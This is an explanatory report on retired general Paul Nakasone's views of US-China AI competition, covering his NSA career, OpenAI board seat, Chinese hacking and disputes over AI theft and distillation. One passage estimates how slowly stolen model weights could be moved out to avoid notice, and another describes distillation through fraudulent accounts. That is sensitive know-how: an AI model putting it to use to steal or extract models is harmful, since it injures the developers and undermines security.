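# Paul Nakasone's views on US-China competition in artificial intelligence

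## Who Paul Nakasone is and where he speaks from

Paul Nakasone is a retired US Army general who led the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command from May 2018 to February 2024. Since June 2024 he has served on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He believes that the United States must stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence, that China will try to steal what American companies build, and that a country can manage the dangers of AI, from lost jobs to autonomous weapons, only while it leads. In a November 2024 interview with The Record, *Nakasone on exploding pagers, life after the NSA and another possible government job*, he said that AI will "always be beneficial as we continue to be the leaders", but that if the United States falls to second place, its adversaries will use AI to monitor Americans and develop cyber weapons.

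The companies he has in mind build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A thief would most want a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because whoever copies them has the model. Some developers give their weights away, and anyone may download and run these open-weight models. A rival can also get part of a model's ability without breaking in, through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. The US government tries to slow Chinese developers with export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China and Chinese access to them.

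### The NSA, Cyber Command and persistent engagement

The NSA gathers intelligence from foreign communications and computer networks. It also makes the codes that protect American secrets and breaks those of other states, and its director is responsible for the security of the government's classified military networks. Cyber Command is a military headquarters that defends the Defense Department's networks and attacks those of adversaries. American law treats the two kinds of work separately, but one officer heads both organisations, an arrangement that officials call the "dual hat". That officer sees what foreign hackers are doing and also commands the forces that can respond.

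Nakasone is associated with a doctrine called persistent engagement, under which Cyber Command operates against adversaries on foreign networks every day, in peacetime, rather than waiting for an attack on the United States. He credits the first Trump administration with the policies and legal authorities that made this possible. In August 2023, while still in office, he described the defensive part of this work, called "hunt forward" operations, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS transcript, *A Front Row View of the NSA*, 2023). A foreign government invites an American team to search its networks for malware and other traces of intruders, and the Americans then try to publish what they find so that the intruder can no longer use the malware. About 19 marines and soldiers went to Ukraine on such a mission on 3 December 2021, less than three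 months before Russia's full-scale invasion. Ukrainians told The Record that the joint teams found more than 90 pieces of malware in the months before the war. When the interviewer put that figure to Nakasone, he claimed only that the missions had "a cumulative impact".

Nakasone's own account of how well persistent engagement works against China is mixed. In March 2025 he gave a second long interview, The Record's *Gen. Paul Nakasone says China is now our biggest cyber threat*, in which he said that the United States had "fallen behind with a deterrent approach to cyberspace" and had lost some of its dynamism "over the past several years". He was in command for most of those years, and by May 2023, during his command, the US government had disclosed that Chinese hackers were positioning themselves inside American infrastructure. He wants more persistent engagement, with prosecutors, private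 companies and allied governments taking part, and does not conclude that it failed.

### From Russian election interference to China

Russia was Nakasone's first priority when he took over the NSA and Cyber Command on 4 May 2018, eighteen months after the presidential election in which it had interfered. He left his Senate confirmation hearings that spring convinced that his job depended on the security of the coming midterm elections. He told the CSIS audience that either the country would have a safe and secure election or "they're going to find a new director and new commander". The Russia Small Group, a joint team from the two organisations, became his model for how they should work together afterwards.

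Nakasone calls 2021 the "inflection point" at which he and his staff came to treat cybersecurity as national security. Investigators were still working through SolarWinds, a Russian intrusion that reached its victims through a software supplier, when a mass hack of Microsoft's email servers came to light in March. In May a ransomware attack hit Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast, and by the summer criminals had struck the meat producer JBS and the software firm Kaseya. He also learned that year to rely on private companies, which own most of the networks involved. By August 2023 an unclassified NSA centre outside the agency's gates was trading information with more than 400 firms in the defence industry.

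In the same CSIS talk he called China "the pacing challenge of our nation", using the Pentagon's term for the rival it measures itself against, and said that his grandchildren's generation would still be dealing with it. He explained the difference from the Cold War by joking that nobody in the 1980s feared Soviet cars would go on sale in Detroit. The Soviet threat was military, whereas China also competes through trade, diplomacy and information. The comparison matters for his later argument about AI, a commercial product with military uses. When his host asked whether China was ahead of the United States in cyber operations and surveillance, or its equal, he answered "No", but added that the Chinese were getting better.

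His estimate of China rose over the next year and a half. In an interview in November 2024 he described it as an adversary many times larger than the United States "in quantity, but not necessarily in quality". He still ranked the Russians first in influence operations, covert campaigns to shape opinion in another country, and thought Chinese attempts looked contrived because the people behind them did not understand how Americans talk. In March 2025 he said China had "eclipsed all of our adversaries" in the scope and scale "and now the sophistication" of its hacking. He pointed to two Chinese state hacking groups, Volt Typhoon, found in American infrastructure, and Salt Typhoon, found in American telecommunications companies. Both had come up in the earlier interview, so his harsher verdict may reflect what investigators learned over the winter or only a firmer tone; he did not say which.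 The verdict is about hacking, and a country can lead in hacking while trailing in building AI models. Nakasone spoke in the March interview of American advantages in AI.

### The Axis of Authoritarianism

Nakasone groups China with Russia, Iran and North Korea in what he calls the "Axis of Authoritarianism". He told The Record in the earlier interview that when he entered the Army in 1986, the world had two pacts, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and soldiers understood it as a free world facing a Soviet bloc. Now he sees several states that share the aim of stopping the United States from carrying out its responsibilities in the world order, by harming or distracting it. As recent evidence, he cited North Korean troops arriving in Russia to fight against Ukraine, Iran supplying Russia with drones, and weapons reaching the Houthis, Hamas and Hezbollah.

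These examples show real military cooperation, most of it around Russia's war, but none of them involves China. The Warsaw Pact had a treaty and a joint command under Moscow, while no treaty binds all four members of Nakasone's axis. So the phrase better describes a shared hostility than an alliance. The difference matters for AI because Russia, Iran and North Korea do not build frontier models that rival the American ones. If the four share what they have, a Chinese lead would strengthen all of their militaries. But if they cooperate only when it suits them, the AI contest is between the United States and China, and the fear of "our adversaries" is mostly a fear of China.

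### His posts since leaving the government

Nakasone has described his working life since 2024 as a portfolio, and the largest part is academic. Vanderbilt University's *Retired General Paul Nakasone named founding director of Institute of National Security* (2024) announced the post that May, and by March 2025 the Nashville institute took up about half his time. It trains students for security careers and does some research. It has released an archive of documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm that used AI and mass data collection for influence operations and profiled 117 members of Congress. Vanderbilt University's *Institute of National Security* page, in a version advertising an upcoming event on 18 November 2026, still named him as leader alongside engineering professor Douglas Adams.

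His seat on OpenAI's board also looks secure. OpenAI's *Our structure* page listed him as an independent director in June 2026, and Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) listed him as a member of the board's Safety and Security Committee that same month. Later changes that year added people, with two bank chief executives joining the board in July and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joining the committee in September.

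The third post is at WitnessAI, which sells software for monitoring and controlling how employees use AI tools. WitnessAI (2024) announced in December 2024 that he had joined its board. Axios (2024) reported that the company had started inside Ballistic Ventures, a venture capital firm Nakasone had joined as an adviser the previous summer, and that he hinted he might join more boards. The latest record of this seat is older than those for the other two posts. Intelligence Community News' *Paul Nakasone joins Accrete as strategic board advisor*, which appears to date from August 2025, listed WitnessAI among his boards, along with OpenAI and a group of mutual funds, when he became an adviser to Accrete, another AI company.

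Nakasone founded and chairs the Nakasone Group, a private firm launched in August 2026 that advises individuals, families and organisations on security (Capps 2026, *VU INS Founding Director Nakasone also building-out national security advisory practice*). He therefore earns part of his living from clients who worry about the threats he describes in public, separately from any work he does for OpenAI.

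### Why OpenAI, and what critics made of it

OpenAI had a reputation to repair when it appointed Nakasone. Its board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he had returned within days while most of the directors left. The company had since disbanded a safety team after several of its leaders quit, according to an Associated Press article in Fortune, *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility thanks to its newest board member* (2024). One of those leaders, Jan Leike, was among the former employees who accused the company of putting speed before safety. Nakasone immediately joined the new Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) said it wanted his help in protecting its training supercomputers, model weights and customers' data, and in using AI to detect cyber attacks.

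Nakasone's own statement that day was a conventional one about a mission that matched his values, but he has since been more specific. He told The Record in November 2024 that AI was the most disruptive technology of the present and near future, and that the United States had to remain the leader in it, which required both security and safety. He hoped to apply what he had learned at the NSA to "securing this incredibly important intellectual property", and said OpenAI "just happened to be the vehicle". Four months later he told The Record that OpenAI's board was the only one he had really wanted to join after government, because of its importance to the nation and to democracies. The two accounts differ on how much the choice of company mattered to him, but both describe a national purpose.

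Senator Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Nakasone's appointment a "huge get" in Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board*. He said nobody in the security community was more respected, and praised Nakasone's "very realistic eye about the fact that China poses a different kind of challenge".

Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked the agency's surveillance files in 2013, took the opposite view. *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision to put a former NSA director on its board* (Roytburg, 2024) quoted his post calling the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". A day later, according to The Decoder, he discussed combining AI with the data that mass surveillance has accumulated. TweakTown's *Edward Snowden warns public about OpenAI after it appointed an NSA director*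 reproduced a post by Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, who wrote that he expected mass surveillance of populations to be AI's biggest application.

Snowden offered no evidence of any arrangement between OpenAI and the NSA, and the company had an obvious need for someone who knows how states steal secrets. But there are grounds for worrying about surveillance, and Nakasone accepts some of them. He has said that AI will have an "incredible impact" on American intelligence work, starting with translation, and that Salt Typhoon's hackers used large language models to find targets in the data they had collected. In office he also defended Section 702, the law that lets American agencies target foreigners abroad, as perhaps their most important authority. Given that record, ChatGPT users can reasonably ask what he thinks a technology company owes its customers. He has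 said much more about protecting their data from China than from the American government.

### The conflict of interest

Nakasone is a director of OpenAI, so when he argues that American AI companies must lead, he is also arguing for his own company's success. His ties to the company have grown closer since he joined. Under the structure that OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation controls the business, and nearly all of the foundation's directors, including Nakasone, also sit on the board of the business. The foundation's main asset is a 26 percent stake in the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Inside Philanthropy notes that groups that monitor the industry worry about this overlap, because the same people are supposed to hold the company to its mission. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to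 its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that the listing could come as soon as 2027. The conflict also arose on a smaller matter, when The Record asked Nakasone about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot competes with ChatGPT. He said that he did not use it and that it was not something "we want to be able to support". His reason was doubt about where the data goes, a serious concern that many people without a stake in OpenAI would also raise.

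On paper, his committee work pushes him in the opposite direction. The Safety and Security Committee reviews OpenAI's models before release and can require fixes or delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, notes that directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests in such decisions, but says the committee only "supposedly" has an effective power to halt a release. Committee members also differ on how much needs fixing. Nakasone said in March 2025 that OpenAI had done "a very good job" of making sure that the models it released were safe and secure. Eighteen months later, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

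The strongest point in Nakasone's favour is that he expressed similar views before he joined OpenAI's board. In 2023, when he was a serving officer with no seat at any AI company, he was already calling China America's generational challenge. That year he also responded to the open letter calling for a temporary pause in training more powerful AI much as he would now. OpenAI did not buy his opinion, but it did choose a director whose opinion suited it, and he would now find it more awkward to change his mind. The record from his time in office is also fuller on China than on AI. When his host at CSIS asked how he thought about China's challenge in advanced technologies, naming AI and quantum computing, he talked about ransomware, new encryption and partnerships with industry, but did not mention AI. His remark that AI will be beneficial as long as America leads dates from the autumn of 2024,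 when he had been on OpenAI's board for more than four months.

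## Chinese espionage and the theft of American AI

Nakasone warned AI companies about theft more than a year before he joined the board of one. On 27 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, he told a House Armed Services subcommittee that the NSA had urged American companies to secure their intellectual property in AI, "because this will be a target of our adversaries". Defense One's *The NSA Is Warning AI Startups* presented this as a warning about China, although he did not name China in that remark. That reading was fair, because the hearing was about countering China and the official record, the House Armed Services Committee's *A Review of the Defense Intelligence Enterprise's Posture and Capabilities* (2024), shows that he put China first in his list of threats. At the same hearing, Representative Jeff Jackson asked whether the new AI might help China more than the United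 States, because the country that is behind has more to gain. The Pentagon's intelligence chief, Ronald Moultrie, preferred to discuss that in closed session.

On 28 September 2023 Nakasone announced that the NSA would open an AI Security Center. According to Clark (2023), in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, it would develop good practice, testing methods and ways of judging risk so that the national security agencies and their contractors could adopt AI safely. Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". The centre was also meant to counter espionage. According to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), an NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, and The Washington Times (2023) quoted Nakasone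 as saying that the centre would help industry understand the threats to its intellectual property. In the same speech he said that the United States led in AI but that its lead "should not be taken for granted", because adversaries who had stolen American technology for decades would now try to "co-opt our advances in AI".

By January 2024, in his last days in office, Nakasone's emphasis had shifted. He testified to the House committee on China alongside the FBI director, Christopher Wray, and his opening statement was about Chinese hackers inside American infrastructure and did not mention AI. Wray, rather than Nakasone, spoke of daily theft from American companies, and said that if every FBI cyber specialist worked only on China, Chinese hackers would still outnumber them by at least 50 to one (House Select Committee on the CCP, *The CCP Cyber Threat to the American Homeland and National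 Security*, 2024).

After he left government, Nakasone became blunter about the American response. CyberScoop's *Former NSA, Cyber Command chief Paul Nakasone says U.S. falling behind* reports that he said in a February 2025 speech that the country was "increasingly behind" its adversaries in cyberspace. In the same speech he imagined an AI agent that could move through a network, adapt to what it found and choose its own targets. In March 2026 he shared a stage with three other former NSA directors and said of the constant intrusions, "I think we've become numb to it". Defense One's *Ex-NSA leaders say Americans are becoming ‘numb’ to cyber threats* (2026) also reports that he said the country was "out of balance" with its adversaries, partly because experienced people were leaving the government. According to CyberScoop's *Former NSA chiefs worry American offensive edge in cybersecurity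 is slipping* (2026), he told the same audience that the government had "lost ground" in its outreach to private companies. The bodies he named included the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where he had placed the AI Security Center.

Nakasone's warning about AI theft has changed little since 2023, but his warnings about hacking have grown steadily more urgent. He gave no example of Chinese theft from an AI company in these speeches, perhaps because the cases he knew of were classified.

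### Sabotage, spying and theft

Nakasone distinguishes three things that Chinese hackers do in American networks. They prepare to disrupt infrastructure, they spy, and they steal technology.

Nakasone cites Volt Typhoon as an example of preparing for disruption. In March 2025 he told The Record that the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of 10,000 people outside Boston, had just discovered Chinese hackers in its systems. He argued that nobody gathers intelligence from a town's water supply, so the hackers must want the ability to "wreak havoc or spark a crisis" during a period of tension with the United States. He suspected that many more intrusions remained undiscovered. At the January 2024 hearing, he had said that an attack on infrastructure in Guam could seriously limit the options of the American commander in the Pacific, who depends on it for communications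 and weapons. AFCEA's *Committee Exposes China’s Funding of Adversaries and Cyber Against the West* reported that he also told the hearing the intrusions were meant to give China "options in a conflict".

This is an inference from where the hackers were, since they had not yet disrupted anything, but it is a strong one. Wray and the heads of two other agencies drew the same conclusion at that hearing, and it is hard to think of another reason for a foreign state to hide in a small water utility. However, Nakasone has become more careful about what should follow. In 2018 he said that a state's attack on critical infrastructure would be "above the threshold of war". When a congressman read the line back to him in 2024, he said he would probably put it differently now.

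Salt Typhoon, by contrast, sought intelligence. Its hackers targeted political figures, the Justice Department and the FBI. Nakasone thinks they wanted to learn whom the Americans had under surveillance, which would have told Beijing which of its agents were exposed. His only claim about AI in his account of either group is that Salt Typhoon used language models to sort through what it had collected, and he offered little support for it. He had been out of government for a year and said he no longer had a relationship with it. When the interviewer asked what he had seen of adversaries using AI, he referred to The Wall Street Journal and other media.

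Neither group's hacking is much evidence of AI theft. Hiding in a water utility takes skill and patience, but it doesn't show that the hackers have broken into OpenAI or Google. Nakasone's figures on the speed of attack and defence are more useful. He said adversaries can exploit a newly patched flaw within five days, before slower organisations have installed the fix. A business then takes almost six months on average to find an intruder in its network, and two more months to remove the intruder.

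These averages cover businesses of every sort, and a leading AI company should do better. But a thief who had six months could take a model's weights slowly. Helen Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, before Nakasone did, put the weights of a leading model at probably several terabytes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). If the file were five terabytes, a thief could remove it in six months at less than 30 gigabytes a day, a small amount compared with the normal traffic of a company that serves AI to millions of people.

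### GoLaxy and AI propaganda

For a time, Nakasone was relaxed about China's use of AI for influence operations. Two weeks before the November 2024 presidential election, he told reporters that Chinese election meddling and AI deepfakes, both of which had worried him when he left the NSA, "really are nonissues to me". He thought interfering in a presidential race was too risky for Beijing, which had targeted particular contests in 2022. Nakasone, by then on OpenAI's board, also said that adversaries' use of ChatGPT was not having an impact, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

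Nakasone sounded different in August 2025 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. He and Brett Goldstein, a Vanderbilt colleague, discussed nearly 400 pages of documents from GoLaxy, the Chinese firm whose papers his institute has released. A security researcher had sent them to Vanderbilt that April. Nakasone said that propagandists could now work "at an efficiency, at a speed and a scale we've never seen before". Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* reported that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. The researchers said the firm had worked with senior intelligence, Communist Party and military bodies, though nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it.

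The evidence of actual campaigns concerns Hong Kong and Taiwan. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that GoLaxy created fake online personas that could adjust their messages to different audiences. The firm allegedly used them before Taiwan's 2024 election and to answer critics of Hong Kong's 2020 national security law. Axios also lists DeepSeek's reasoning model among the firm's tools, but DeepSeek did not release that model until January 2025, a year after Taiwan voted. GoLaxy must have used a different tool in that election, and it was probably less advanced.

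The documents describe preparation for targeting Americans, but the researchers did not show that GoLaxy had run a campaign against them. The company had profiled at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other political figures and thought leaders, and it appeared to be tracking journalists and thousands of right-wing influencers. GoLaxy denied the findings and said that it relied mainly on open data and did not specially collect data on American officials, but it removed references to its government work from its website. Axios could not verify the documents in August 2025, when they were not yet public. *The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson, has since made the archive public.

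Nakasone's two statements are compatible because he was talking about effects in 2024 and capacity in 2025. Evidence of effects is still missing, and Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Nextgov/FCW that it "remains unclear" whether AI gives influence operations more impact. But the GoLaxy case exposes a weakness in Nakasone's earlier reassurance, because OpenAI can monitor what propagandists do with ChatGPT but not what they do with an open-weight Chinese model on their own computers.

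### How much of China's progress rests on theft

Nakasone has not said how much of China's progress in AI comes from theft. When The Record asked him about DeepSeek in March 2025, he called for an American strategy and did not accuse the company of theft. Others in Washington have made much stronger claims. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China found in November 2026 that "much of" China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* asserts that Chinese developers cannot train state-of-the-art models independently. Yusuf Mahmood testified to the House committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese companies use distillation to create near-frontier models "without costly innovation".

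There is good evidence that Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale. Toner told the Senate Judiciary Committee the same month that Anthropic had traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models, made through over 24,000 accounts, to the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Google had reported similar activity, as had OpenAI in a memo to Congress while Nakasone was on its board. The American companies compete with the firms they accuse, so their claims alone would not be conclusive, but the House chairmen write that federal investigations also found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to harvest outputs. At a hearing in June, lawmakers discussed reports that Alibaba had targeted Anthropic in the same way, according to IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets* (2026).

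Whether this counts as theft is less clear. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and academics distil other people's models for research. The Chinese firms broke the American companies' terms of service, which is a breach of contract. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that nobody can be certain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage forbid what the firms did.

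The larger disagreement is about what distillation can do. Training on a stronger model's answers saves a developer some of the work of finding or writing good data, but the developer still needs chips, engineers, its own model and a method of training it. Toner therefore says that distillation cannot be used to steal a model wholesale. She thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies stay close behind American ones, and says the public evidence does not show how much it contributes.

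Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave the House committee on China examples of techniques that Chinese laboratories developed themselves (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). DeepSeek developed a version of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the parts of a text to one another, that needs less computing, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot designed a model architecture that can take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once with far less computing and memory. It also built a model that stores its weights as very low-precision numbers, which makes it cheaper to run. Chan attributes this interest in efficiency to a shortage of chips and money. The laboratories have published much of the work, so American researchers can judge it.

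These examples are hard to reconcile with the America First Policy Institute's claim, because a model's answers do not reveal how its attention mechanism works, so nobody could have obtained these designs by distillation. The examples are consistent with the House chairmen's milder claim, since a laboratory can invent an efficient architecture and then train a model that uses it on answers from Claude or ChatGPT. To measure how much distillation contributes, someone would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data and compare the results. Only the Chinese companies could do that, and they have no reason to publish the answer. On the public evidence, distillation helps Chinese developers follow American ones more closely and more cheaply, but the claim that it explains most of their progress is unproven.

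Other cases involve conventional theft of secrets. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, became the first person convicted of AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. He took large amounts of confidential material from Google in 2022 and 2023, much of it about the company's AI chips, starting before Nakasone's first public warning. Macias (2026) reports in *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony* that a former CIA officer told senators Ding then used the technology to build a company. Toner's testimony includes two more cases. In 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology, and in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading American laboratories. She does not attribute either to China,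 and none of the three cases involved the weights of a frontier model.

Some people believe the real losses are much greater. Gladstone AI, a private firm that has investigated the laboratories' security, concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all of them (The Washington Times, 2025). It based this on interviews with laboratory staff, intelligence officers and hackers. The firm may be right, since careful spies leave little public evidence, but interviews cannot establish what was taken.

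China's reasons to steal are also growing. Andrew Lohn, who works at the same Georgetown centre as Toner, testified that until recently Beijing had limited motives. It blocks American AI services at home and has been promoting its own chips, and its companies compete more by spreading good, cheap models widely than by building the most capable one. But the best American models now find software flaws well enough to give their owner an advantage in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public, so China would have had to steal it to learn what the model could do. The American companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed flaws, which would be worth stealing even without the models.

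Former officials made a similar point to the House Intelligence Committee in July. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said that China's spy service would now be looking at "frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that American counterintelligence had "lagged way behind", partly because counterterrorism had drawn people away from tracking Chinese spies. This evidence supports Nakasone's 2023 statement that AI companies would be a target, but it does not show that their Chinese competitors would be weak without stolen technology.

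### What better security would stop

Nakasone's advice is strongest on model weights, because better security at the laboratories would do most to protect them. The weights are stored in a file on computers that the company controls, so it can limit who reads the file and how much data leaves the building. A thief who copied the weights would not need the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training took. Toner cites a 2024 analysis by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that the companies could make many improvements immediately, but that others would take years of investment before the companies could resist the most capable attackers.

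Research secrets are harder to protect. The hack of OpenAI's internal channels was an ordinary intrusion, and tighter controls on copying might have caught Ding sooner. But the secret of a training method may fit in a single sentence, which researchers will remember when they change employers. A company could respond by distrusting its Chinese-born staff, but this would do considerable harm. Lohn argues that American policies that repelled foreign researchers have already helped China to recruit them, and Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reported that some witnesses at the June hearing cautioned against broad anti-China measures. The Mercor breach took place at a supplier, where a laboratory's own defences offer no protection unless it holds its contractors to the same standard.

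Ordinary cybersecurity does little against distillation, because the distiller opens accounts and asks questions as a customer would, rather than breaking in. A company can look for suspicious patterns of use, close the accounts and warn its competitors, but Toner notes that stricter blocking would also shut out legitimate users. Lohn wants the NSA's AI Security Center, which Nakasone founded, to help by passing warnings between the companies and the intelligence agencies, and says that the NSA's information-sharing bodies need stable staffing to do this. The centre may matter most for countering distillation, though Nakasone has said little about the subject.

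No security measure would stop Chinese laboratories from making their own discoveries or learning from published research. Toner and Chan regard the laboratories' own innovations as genuine. The more these innovations account for China's progress, the less American companies would gain by protecting everything they own. Lohn nevertheless thinks Congress should demand proof of good security before it gives AI companies more help, such as energy for their data centres or relief from regulation. Otherwise, he argues, American taxpayers could be paying for China's progress too.

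## What he says American leadership requires

Good security would stop China from copying American models, but the United States would stay ahead only if its companies kept building better ones. Nakasone thinks staying ahead requires a national strategy. When The Record asked him in March 2025 how to think about DeepSeek, he said the country needed a plan for data, energy, semiconductors and, "importantly, talent". He was still waiting for the new Trump administration to produce one.

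He had made a broader version of the request the previous November, five months after joining OpenAI's board. According to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt experts discuss the future of AI at congressional briefing* (2024), he told congressional staff that a federal strategy should address ethics and displaced workers as well as global competition. He also complained about the patchwork of AI rules states were writing.

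### Data, energy, semiconductors and talent

Semiconductors perform the calculations needed to train and run AI models. To train a language model, a company feeds it text in batches, measures its error in predicting each next word, and slightly adjusts billions of weights to reduce that error. Repeating this process enough times requires thousands of specialised chips working in parallel, and serving users afterwards requires more chips.

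Energy runs the chips and cools them. Jesse Spencer-Smith, the Vanderbilt data scientist who briefed the staff alongside Nakasone, said training ChatGPT 3.5 took around 50 gigawatt-hours over 100 days. That averages about 21 megawatts, roughly what 17,000 American homes use.

The model learns from data, which includes text, code and images, as well as problems and worked answers that companies pay experts to write. Talent means the people who decide how to use the other resources. Their good ideas can partly make up for a shortage of hardware, as the Chinese laboratories' efficient designs show.

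Nakasone has said far more about talent than about the other three. He calls talent "the number one thing we need for the future" in Vanderbilt University's *General Nakasone Stresses Cyber Talent and Radical Partnerships at DistrictCon* (2025). He wants a digital version of the National Defense Education Act, which funded science and language teaching after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The Record's *Putting the human back into AI is key* quotes him asking for "policy people who can code and coders who can do policy". His institute planned to place 25 Vanderbilt interns in federal agencies in 2025, according to The Record's *Nakasone on his new gig at Vanderbilt, deliberations at OpenAI* (2024). He also worried that the mass dismissals of early 2025 would make people doubt whether the government was a good place to work.

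All of this would help the government use AI and defend its networks. It would do less for the companies that train frontier models, because they compete for a small number of experienced researchers, and a student who starts university now will not become one for years.

Nakasone has talked about data mostly in terms of privacy and who holds Americans' information, rather than what AI models are trained on. He took questions from the congressional staff about semiconductors, but in his interviews he has mentioned chips and energy without saying how many data centres to build, where the power should come from or who should pay.

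OpenAI had already published this list in January 2025, two months before his interview, when it wrote in an economic blueprint that "chips, data, energy and talent are the keys to winning on AI". Nakasone brought part of it from government. NSA's *GEN Nakasone Offers Insight into Future of Cybersecurity and SIGINT* (2023) reports a speech he gave while still in office about "the three P's", which did not include energy or chips: competition with the People's Republic of China, public-private partnerships and people.

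OpenAI has an obvious interest in cheap power for its data centres and has argued for it publicly. In a policy paper, OpenAI (2025) says that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, a third of total US capacity. The figure somewhat overstates China's advantage, because most of the new capacity was solar and wind, which produce well below their maximum over a year. But China is still building capacity faster than the United States, and data centres need a grid connection to train models.

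The US government has since adopted much of this programme. The administration published an AI Action Plan in July 2025, and that October OpenAI (2025) told the White House it was pleased that the plan recognised the importance of chips, data, talent and energy. Anyone who still wants a national strategy has to explain what this plan lacks, and Nakasone has not done so in any detail.

### Export controls

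Nakasone has taken no clear public position on export controls, although they are Washington's main way of using semiconductors against China. His silence matters because people who share his goal disagree about whether to restrict chip sales. Supporters of strict controls say that Chinese developers lack advanced chips more than anything else, so selling them these chips gives away an American advantage. Opponents reply that sales earn money for American chipmakers and keep Chinese companies dependent on them, while a ban encourages China to make its own chips. Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance in chips, which weakens the last point. The Trump administration has moved towards the opponents' position by approving sales to China of two less powerful chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308.

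People who want America to lead in AI can still disagree about whether to export advanced chips. *The Real AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to export them to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Others would give the same reason for keeping the chips at home.

### Radical partnerships

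Nakasone uses the term "radical partnerships" for close cooperation between government, companies and universities. He described the idea to The Record as an exchange: the government has intelligence about foreign hackers, private companies control most of the networks and cloud systems those hackers attack, and universities have unused expertise.

The idea grew out of his work at the NSA. He told the CSIS audience in 2023 that the head of the cybersecurity firm Mandiant had come to the agency to describe what turned out to be the SolarWinds intrusion. The visit helped persuade Nakasone that the NSA needed an unclassified building where companies could talk to its experts. Companies came, he said, because the agency could offer them foreign intelligence in return. He later placed the AI Security Center there. The Associated Press reported that the center would work with industry, national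 laboratories, universities and international partners.

This has worked well in cybersecurity, where companies and the government both want the intruder out. In AI their interests overlap less. A company may be glad to learn that Chinese hackers are targeting its model weights but reluctant to tell the government about a weakness in its own product. Sharing also raises a civil liberties problem. The Record's *A hard truth in Munich*, an account of a security conference in early 2026, reports Nakasone as saying that companies see things governments do not, sometimes because intelligence agencies lack the legal authority to collect them. He wanted the companies to share what they see. But if the law forbids an agency to collect something, a company that volunteers it may be helping the agency get around the law.

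Partnerships this close also make it unclear who is speaking for whom. At a Vanderbilt summit in 2025, Nakasone interviewed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He did so on behalf of the university institute he directs, but he also helps to oversee OpenAI. Vanderbilt University's *Sam Altman on future AI* (2025) reports that Altman, like Nakasone, called for government, universities and companies to work together. In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, to advise on national security and on work with American allies. Rogelberg's *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (2026) reports that Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, thought the move could raise concerns about conflicts of interest.

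### The Anthropic dispute

In early 2026 the government's treatment of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, tested Nakasone's commitment to partnership. After a dispute about the limits Anthropic placed on military use of its models, President Trump said the government would blacklist the company, and the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", a label officials normally reserve for suppliers whose products a foreign adversary might sabotage. OpenAI, meanwhile, had signed its own agreement to provide AI for classified Pentagon systems.

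Nakasone objected to the designation within days. "We need Anthropic. We need OpenAI," he told a conference in California in March, adding that all the large language model companies should be working with the government. Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* reports that he called it "just not right" and warned that it could undo the Pentagon's decades of work to win Silicon Valley's trust.

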